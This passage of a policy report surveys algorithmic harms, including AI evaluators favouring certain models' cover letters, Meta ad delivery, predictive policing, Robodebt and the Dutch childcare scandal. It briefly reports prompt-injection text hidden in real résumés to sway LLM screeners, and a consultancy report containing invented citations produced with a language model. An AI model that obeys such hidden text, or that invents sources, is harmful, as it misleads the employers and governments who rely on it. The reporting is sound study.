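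*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* covers the case in which every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of the models scored the letters out of ten. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of writing models, the choice of model pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates off the shortlist. Random variation in the scores alone displaced about two, so the worst pairing roughly doubled the number of mistakes.

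That effect is small for an average applicant, but evaluators consistently marked down letters from the two small models that people can run free on a laptop, so it tends to hurt applicants who don't pay for a better one. The employer can't notice this because it doesn't know which model each applicant used.

Most of these applicants use a chatbot for convenience and don't know which model will read the result, so they aren't exploiting anything. Applicants who hide text in a résumé clearly intend to exploit the screening software, but no bias is involved. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés contained text aimed at screening software and invisible to human readers.

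Employers can reduce self-preference fairly easily. Xu and colleagues told the evaluating models to ignore who had written a résumé, or had smaller models with a weaker preference vote alongside them. These changes cut the preference for AI-written over human-written summaries by 17% to 63%.

### Housing and job advertisements on Facebook

Deployers have a steadier incentive to exploit bias than outsiders do, because differences between groups can be profitable. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses a target audience, and the advertising system then selects which members of that audience see the ad, based on predictions of who will find it relevant. Race and sex can help predict what people click on. Researchers found that Facebook delivered housing and job ads unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser had targeted a balanced audience.

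In June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads and settled the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* summarizes the complaint, which alleged that Meta let advertisers use traits such as race, religion and disability to decide who was eligible to see a housing ad. The complaint also alleged that Meta offered a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, that this tool could take protected traits into account, and that Meta's delivery system relied partly on those traits to decide who saw an ad.

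A landlord who uses a targeting option to keep Black tenants away is clearly exploiting the system. The delivery system is harder to classify, since a racial gap could arise without anyone at Meta wanting one. The government alleged that Meta had intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed its algorithms to rely on them (disparate treatment), and that the results differed between groups (disparate impact). The case was settled, so no court decided between these accounts. The gap was exploitation if Meta knew about it and kept it because relevant ads made money, and a side effect if Meta did not know.

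Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads and to build a new delivery system. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), a statement by Meta's head of civil rights, explains that once enough people have seen an ad, the new system estimates the racial and sex make-up of those viewers and compares it with that of the eligible audience. Because Meta does not ask users their race, the system estimates it from surnames and census statistics. It then adjusts who sees the ad and repeats the comparison throughout the campaign. Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023, although the settlement did not require this.

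The government and Meta also agreed on numerical targets for the end of 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The targets covered the vast majority of housing ads. For 91.7% of those ads, the actual audience had to be within 10% of the eligible audience by sex, and for 81.0%, by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer would check compliance, and a court would oversee it until June 2026.

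Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Facebook, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility" but one of will. The settlement mostly supports this, since Meta built within months something it had not built during years of complaints. But "eliminating" is too strong a word, because under those targets nearly a fifth of the ads could miss the 10% limit for race.

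The system has two further gaps. First, Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system covers only ads that the advertiser has labelled as housing, job or credit ads. An advertiser can therefore avoid the correction by not labelling the ad. Second, the system compares viewers with the audience that the advertiser chose, so if that audience is already lopsided, the system will reproduce the imbalance. Meta limits this by barring advertisers from targeting labelled ads by age, gender or postcode.

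### Personalised pay and prices

A company can also profit from differences between individuals. Veena Dubal, a law professor, coined the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" in a 2023 article in the *Columbia Law Review* for companies' use of detailed personal data to pay workers different amounts for much the same work.

A ride-hailing company's system might predict that one driver will accept $9 for a trip while another will accept no less than $12. If the company offers each driver the lowest amount they will accept, it keeps an extra $3 whenever the first driver takes the trip. Personalised pricing uses the same kind of prediction to find the most that each customer will pay.

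A system that sets pay according to the low offers people will accept can produce pay gaps between groups without knowing anyone's race or sex. People often accept low offers because they need the money today. If that need is more common in one group, the group will earn less for the same work, and the gap may look like a neutral response to supply and demand. This kind of pay-setting therefore falls between profiting from group differences and exploiting personal weakness.

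The evidence here comes from real workplaces but is mostly qualitative. Dubal relied on fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers, who can describe unpredictable pay but can't see the formula that sets it. People outside the companies can't easily tell how much of the difference between two drivers' pay reflects personal data and how much reflects time, place and demand.

Lawmakers have mainly responded by requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to tell the customer so. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their earnings, including the price of individual jobs. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. These rules don't forbid the practice, and a driver who learns that an algorithm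 set the fare still doesn't know what it offered other drivers.

### Systems that exploit people's weaknesses

The EU's AI Act prohibits some exploitation through two clauses of Article 5, in force since February 2025, which deal with manipulation and with vulnerable people. Each clause prohibits only practices that meet all of its conditions.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): vulnerability |
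|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
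| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

The clause on vulnerability does not require any trickery. A perfectly truthful offer can break it.

A bank could use a model to predict from bank records which customers are about to run out of money, then offer them free debt advice and smaller repayments. The bank is acting on their economic situation and probably changing what they do, but this will likely reduce harm, so the Act permits it.

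A lender would very probably break Article 5(1)(b) if it used the same model to send those customers loan offers at extreme interest rates, timed for the day their money runs out, and expected most of them to default. It would be using an AI system to target people because of their economic situation and leading them to borrow when they otherwise would not have, with serious debt the likely result. Both companies use the same prediction, so an inspector who examined only the model could not tell the legal use from the illegal one.

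Many cases will be less clear. The Act's preamble accepts ordinary lawful advertising, and most advertising tries to change behaviour. A ride-hailing company that underpays an indebted driver by $3 is acting on an economic vulnerability, but a court might not consider $3 a significant harm, even though the losses add up over a year. Grief or a weakness for gambling probably does not count as a vulnerability on its own, because the Act lists only age, disability and social or economic situation. A system that exploited either would have to fall under the clause on manipulation, and manipulation is harder to prove.

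Social media for teenagers is the largest real borderline case. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 47 US states and add safety measures for children. The states accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. Under the proposed terms, Meta would cap children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit the display of "like" counts.

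Children are clearly vulnerable because of their age, and the alleged harm was serious. But the settlement cut the trial short, so the allegation that Meta meant to exploit children remains unproven. A "like" count also needs no AI, whereas a feed that learns what keeps a particular child scrolling is much closer to what the Act describes.

The payment was about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. At that year's rate, Meta would earn enough to pay the $115,054 housing penalty in under 20 seconds. The two cases concerned different laws and harms, but the housing penalty alone can't have been much of a deterrent.

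### What exploitation adds to the case for governance

The evidence is strongest for exploitation by companies. The cases about advertising, pay and social media concern products that millions of people use, although settlements left the main allegations untested. Outsiders did attack Tay and hide text in résumés, but it is doubtful that they exploited a bias. The clearest examples of outsiders attacking a system's fairness are still laboratory experiments. The argument for new rules is therefore stronger if it is based more on what companies gain from bias than on the threat of sabotage by outsiders.

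A rule against exploiting bias may be hard to enforce if it depends on intent. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion piece, argues that an attacker could train a system on data already known to be biased, and the result would look like carelessness. A company could hide discrimination in lending or hiring in the same way. The piece concludes that motive may not matter, because the bias does damage either way. Article 5 of the EU AI Act partly follows this logic, since it covers a harmful effect on behaviour as well as a harmful aim.

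Exploitation also makes a problem harder to fix, because an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another. An accidental bias may return after a developer corrects it, as the data changes, but nobody is trying to bring it back. Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse, but users found one the company had missed. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI governance, similarly found that technical defences often work against the attacks their designers had in mind but fail against new ones.

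They conclude that resistance to attack should be a requirement throughout a system's life. Before release, the developer of a high-risk system would work out who might attack it and have testers attempt such attacks. After release, the organisation running it would log attempted attacks, report incidents and fix weaknesses as they appear.

A bias audit can't replace a security test, because an audit typically uses ordinary inputs, while a security test checks how the system behaves when somebody supplies hostile inputs or tampers with the training data. A hiring tool could pass its annual audit and still contain planted unfairness of the sort that Luo and Shu describe. A security test could also find no vulnerabilities in a tool that routinely marks women down without an attacker's involvement.

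Neither test would do much to stop a deployer that profits from the system working as designed. The lender with the ruinous loans may have an accurate model and excellent security. To stop this lender, a regulator has to examine how it uses the predictions, and must be able to demand records of that use.

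## Unintended side effects of deployed algorithms

Many algorithms have harmed people whom nobody meant to harm. Sociologists studied this kind of outcome long before computers made decisions. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, examines why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. One cause is ignorance, since people can't learn everything relevant before they act. Another is error, such as assuming that a method will keep working because it worked before. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the intended result so badly that they don't consider what else might happen.

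An unintended side effect can still be foreseeable. Suppose a navigation app sends heavy traffic down a quiet street. The developer only wanted to shorten journeys, and perhaps it could not have predicted the problem. Once residents complain, however, the developer knows about the traffic, and if it changes nothing, it has chosen to accept the harm. Often a developer doesn't know about a side effect but would have found it by running an obvious test. People generally blame an organisation for harm that it foresaw or should have foreseen, and negligence law in many countries applies roughly the same standard, so a lack of intent is a weak defence on its own.

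Writers on AI ethics often use "side effect" broadly. *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Benjamins and Salazar García, 2020) counts biased data, unexplained decisions and loss of privacy as "non-desired side effects". Computer scientists often use the term much more narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything the robot might damage. If the designer instead penalises every change to the room, the robot might stop people from changing anything.

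In this technical sense, a side effect is damage a system does because its objective leaves out something people care about. Many harms from deployed algorithms don't fit this definition, because the system only produced a score and an institution did the damage by acting on it. An American health-care algorithm that only ranked patients is a good reason to doubt Amodei and colleagues' expectation that systems that only make recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm.

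### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used ranking algorithm. Optum sold the algorithm, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review.

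Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

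Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The cause was the use of cost as a proxy for illness. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.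 An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, and a developer who compared the scores only with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm would know in advance, so 46.5% is better understood as a measure of the problem than as a forecast of what a better algorithm would do.

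Their experiment with different targets is more useful to a developer. They trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients it ranked in the top 3% were Black. When it predicted chronic conditions that would flare up, the share was 26.7%. The patients in the cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the other model, a difference that might matter to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money.

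NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary of the study, notes that bias falls significantly when a model considers health status as well as spending. After the researchers retrained the algorithm, its bias fell by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. The original algorithm did not account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients.

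Optum could probably have foreseen the problem, because researchers had known for at least two decades that Black Americans receive less care than equally ill White Americans. But predicting cost was normal practice across the industry, including at non-profit hospitals and government agencies. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This looks like the kind of error Merton described, in which people keep using an established method without asking whether it suits the new purpose.

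When a developer has no better target than a proxy, leaving information out of the model may improve the results, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper that returns to the health-care case. For example, if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a person's address helps to predict arrest but may not help much to predict whether the person commits crimes. A model that ignores addresses could then predict crime better, even though it predicts arrests less accurately.

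### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol, and those patrols then add to the records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons police have 60 recorded crimes from the first and 40 from the second. Every day the software sends the patrol to the first district because it has more records. The officers record one crime there, and the crime in the second district goes unrecorded.

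After 100 days the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district now appears to have four times as much crime as the second, up from one and a half times at the start. The patrol never visits the second district, so further data will not correct the mistake. Each record is accurate, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find no errors.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a published algorithm from PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-White, low-income areas as elsewhere, although a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The software would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents. When the researchers assumed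 that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, the forecasts became steadily more concentrated on the same places.

In the mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), police choose which district to visit at random, with probability proportional to each district's recorded crimes. This is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. If police discover a crime on their visit, they add another ball of that district's colour.

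This gentler rule still fails. With equal crime rates, the first district's share of the patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If those records are 60 and 40, the share would most likely settle between 50% and 70%, and more data would not move it towards the correct 50%. The result is worse with unequal crime rates. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to the first district and 11% of visits to the second, the second eventually gets all the patrols.

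Crimes reported by residents are recorded regardless of where police patrol, so including them reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the error by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit each district. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district and 10% in another, the department would discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% in the second. In simulations, this brought patrols back into line with crime rates. The correction depends on discovered and reported crimes following the true crime rate, but the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is uneven.

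Evidence from actual policing is more reassuring. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime.

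The trial is a limited test of feedback. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm. They compared it with analysts, so the result shows only that it was no more biased than the existing method, which may have been biased itself. Both kinds of map also covered the same divisions on alternating days, so a slow feedback loop could have affected both without showing up in the comparison.

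The type of crime being forecast probably matters most. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, whereas police mostly find drug crime by looking for it. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their result might not hold for software that learns from arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that crime reports are biased too, since some communities call the police more readily than others. That is true, but differences in reporting don't produce a runaway feedback loop unless patrols change how much people report. The case against software that learns from drug arrests is strong, and much stronger than the case against software that forecasts burglary.

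Police departments can't easily call these feedback loops unforeseeable now, since the research on them is about a decade old and the EU's AI Act has a rule about them. Hiring tools can create the same kind of loop.

### Many employers using one model

Some side effects appear only when many organisations use the same product. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all qualified applicants. If they decide independently, only about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model with the same cut-off, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. The average applicant gets five rejections either way, but with the shared model the same people get all of them.

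In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested models on standard datasets and found that those trained on the same data reliably concentrated their failures on the same individuals, a pattern they call outcome homogenization. Results were mixed for models that different organisations had adapted from one general-purpose model, and depended on the method of adaptation.

Employers can also lose out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that when competing firms adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their hires can fall even though the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. Suppose two firms, picking in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's recruiters independently rank the candidates correctly half the time and at random otherwise. The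 algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, and it gives both firms the same ranking. The good candidate is hired about 92% of the time when the firms rely on their own recruiters but 90% of the time when both use the algorithm, because the second firm is more likely to hire a good candidate the first firm missed if it has its own ranking.

| Methods used | First firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Second firm's chance | Chance that either firm does |
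|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 45.8% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| First uses the algorithm, second uses recruiters | 54.2% | 40.8% | 95.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% | 45.0% | 90.0% |

Each of the two firms does better with the hiring algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When the algorithm ranks a good candidate too low, the second firm repeats the mistake because it takes the next name on the same list. Recruiters ranking the candidates independently would have had another chance to notice that person.

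The loss in this example is under two percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market, and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The stronger objection to shared models is therefore that some good applicants may never get an interview anywhere, even if the overall quality of hires is high. The timing of exclusion also matters. *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI* points out that bias in the first year or two of a career can deprive somebody of the training that the rest of their career depends on.

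There is less evidence of this happening in real labour markets. The experience of the applicant suing Workday fits the pattern, but one person's rejections aren't enough to establish it. An employer can't detect the problem in its own records because it doesn't know where else its rejected applicants applied. A vendor with thousands of customers could detect it more easily.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of what can happen when automation removes human checks, although it was rule-based and not an AI system in the usual sense. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office recorded it by the year. Officials used to investigate mismatches, for instance by asking employers for payslips, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the welfare agency automated the process in 2016, it sent out about 20,000 notices a week at the peak.

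The agency now expected recipients to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't, the software divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaged over the year, her A$26,000 looks like A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplification of the real rules), an income of A$1,000 would cancel it entirely, and the agency would demand A$6,500 that she did not owe. People with casual or seasonal work were the most exposed to this mistake, and they are also likely to need benefits between jobs.

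The averaging stopped in November 2019, when the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had claimed from a recipient named Deanna Amato. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and that Cabinet approved the scheme the next year without learning of that advice. Members of an appeals tribunal later ruled against averaged debts, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor stopped the scheme.

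Ministers and officials presumably didn't intend to bill people who owed nothing. But some officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began, and many more learned of the errors while it ran. The government expected large savings, and Merton's "immediacy of interest" describes its conduct better than ignorance does.

Besides refunding or cancelling the debts, the government agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to an appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Together, the two payments average less than A$1,500 per affected person.

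Officials elsewhere have also automated decisions without giving people a workable way to contest them. In the Indian state of Telangana, the government cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards without notice between 2014 and 2019, as Olivia Varley-Winter reported in Real World Data Science in 2024. Some errors came from confusing a claimant with a car owner of the same name. At least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, or about 140,000 if that rate applies to all of them. Varley-Winter argues that an agency trying to cut costs has little reason to correct such errors, because better data would mean fewer "frauds" to report.

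Her account of England's 2020 school grades shows that openness doesn't solve this problem. After the pandemic cancelled exams, officials used an algorithm to assign grades, based partly on each school's past results. The method was fairly simple, and officials had tried to explain it. But students had no clear way to appeal, and some lost university places before the government gave way and used teachers' estimates instead.

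### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a learning system was part of the problem. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and can demand the money back if they weren't entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk classification model that learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why an application had a high score.

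The Dutch tax authority's model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

High scores harmed families because the rules were unusually harsh. Under the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach, a family could have to repay the whole year's allowance because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused many of them a payment plan after labelling them as fraudsters, and some lost their homes. The government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

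A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair the following month. The resignation had limited political effect, since Rutte's party won the election in March and the same four parties eventually formed the next government.

It is hard to tell how much of this harm the model caused. Some families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies, which didn't depend on individual risk scores. The all-or-nothing rule would also have ruined families selected at random. The model probably led officials to apply those rules disproportionately to people without Dutch nationality, while making the selection look neutral. The harm was known by 2017, when the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families and one of the tax authority's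 own legal advisers recommended compensating them.

### Generative AI in public services and hiring

Generative AI systems, which produce text rather than scores, have side effects that are harder to count. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after a university researcher found references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work. The report was about the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and the invented quotation was attributed to the judgment in Amato, the case that had led to the end of Robodebt. The government said the recommendations still stood, so the practical damage was probably small. The errors were easy to foresee, since invented references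 were by then among the best-known faults of language models.

Errors of emphasis are harder to notice than invented sources. English councils have begun to use language models to summarise social workers' notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the real case notes of 617 people, swapped the gender and had several models summarise both versions. Summaries by Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, and tended to play down women's needs. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. If social workers rely on summaries like Gemma's, women could receive less care than men with the same needs. The study did not follow any decisions about care, and it is not clear which models councils use, so this is a risk rather than a documented harm.

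In hiring, the main side effect so far may be that applications have become less informative. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, so it gave an employer some evidence of the applicant's ability and interest. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that employers on Freelancer.com preferred applicants who tailored their proposals to the job, but that this preference disappeared after language models became common. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

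This differs from the earlier cases because no single organisation could have prevented it. The developers sold a writing tool that worked as advertised, and each applicant had a good reason to use it. If an employer responds to the many polished letters by having a language model grade them, it may encounter another side effect, the preference for certain models' writing that researchers found in 2026.

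## Whether these harms justify special rules for AI

A serious harm is not enough to justify a new rule, since existing law may already cover it and a badly designed rule can do damage of its own. The argument for special duties on those who build and use AI has five premises:

1. AI systems have caused real and serious harm through biased outputs, exploitation of bias and unintended side effects.
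2. These harms are worse than those of the human decisions that AI replaces, or different in kind.
3. Developers and deployers will not correct them unprompted.
4. Existing law does not reach them.
5. The proposed duties would reduce the harms without doing greater harm.

The premise about existing law needs legal evidence, which follows later. So does evidence on how well audits, human review and appeals work, which is needed for the half of the last premise about whether the duties would reduce harm. *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an essay in which four law scholars argue that AI may reinforce inequality in ways current US doctrine is poorly equipped to handle.

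### How common the harms are

The famous cases show that serious harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Journalists and researchers picked them because they were shocking, and nobody counted the systems that did no harm. Without that count, we can't tell whether twenty notorious failures came from 100 systems, which would be alarming, or from 100,000, which would be fairly reassuring.

Incident databases help a little in deciding whether AI needs special rules. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports, and Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 of its incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. People also used AI much more and reporters paid closer attention to it, so the increase doesn't show that AI became 56% more dangerous. The databases are more useful as a record of what can go wrong. An agency that plans to automate benefit checks can look up how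 earlier attempts failed, so it will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the same problems.

A database also omits harms that nobody notices. Patients whom the American health-care algorithm ranked too low could not tell that it had done so, and researchers discovered the problem only because they had access to a hospital's records.

To measure how often these harms occur, researchers need complete records, including those of systems that worked well. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against those applicants, meaning that the position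 failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

These figures cover one vendor some years ago, and only 40% of applicants had stated their race. Still, they suggest that biased outputs in hiring happen more than rarely, but not usually.

### Judges and recruiters as the alternative

The best-known evidence that software can improve on human decisions concerns bail. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based mainly on whether the defendant is likely to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to predict this using the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

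Comparing the algorithm fairly with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They began with people whom lenient judges had released, because their later conduct was on record. The algorithm then chose the riskiest of them for jail until it was jailing as many as a stricter judge would, and the researchers compared its results with that judge's.

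The algorithm did better in one simulation, cutting crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to return to court, though violent crime fell too.

The simulation lets the algorithm make every decision, whereas real judges can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Some algorithms have a much smaller advantage over people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to predict, from short descriptions, which defendants would reoffend.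 Their combined answers were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS tool.

Recruiters don't always do better than software either. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a field experiment with more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting where applicants' careers stood a year later.

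The same experiment found a side effect that comparing scores would have missed. Many applicants had to record their answers with no interviewer present, which cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The recorded format may have contributed more to these effects than the AI did. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports on a different experiment in which applicants who had a conversation with an AI interviewer reported half as much gender discrimination as those who spoke to a human interviewer.

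A Danish study found a smaller gender gap when recruiters searched for candidates themselves than in an AI's recommendations, and the smallest gap when the two were combined. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. When recruiters searched alone, they contacted women at 81% of the rate for men. The AI's top recommendations included women at only 70% of the rate for men. When recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves, they contacted women at 85% of the rate for men.

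The recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, so the difference between 81% and 85% may partly reflect differences between the vacancies. One of the two authors also works for Jobindex. The AI's low figure is harder to dismiss, and the researchers suspect that the AI learned from data from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

The most extensive comparison for language models is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026). They gave 29 models invented candidates in 177 occupations and compared the results with past experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. The table shows how much more or less often each group succeeded than otherwise identical candidates, using the 20 models trained to follow instructions.

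| Group | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% less often | 6% less often |

The models come much closer than employers to equal treatment on race and disability, but are further from it on gender. The comparison is rough, because the models were told each candidate's group while employers had to infer it from a name or a detail in the application. Still, the 32% and 41% figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that human recruiters are the fair alternative.

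### Scale, secrecy and shared mistakes

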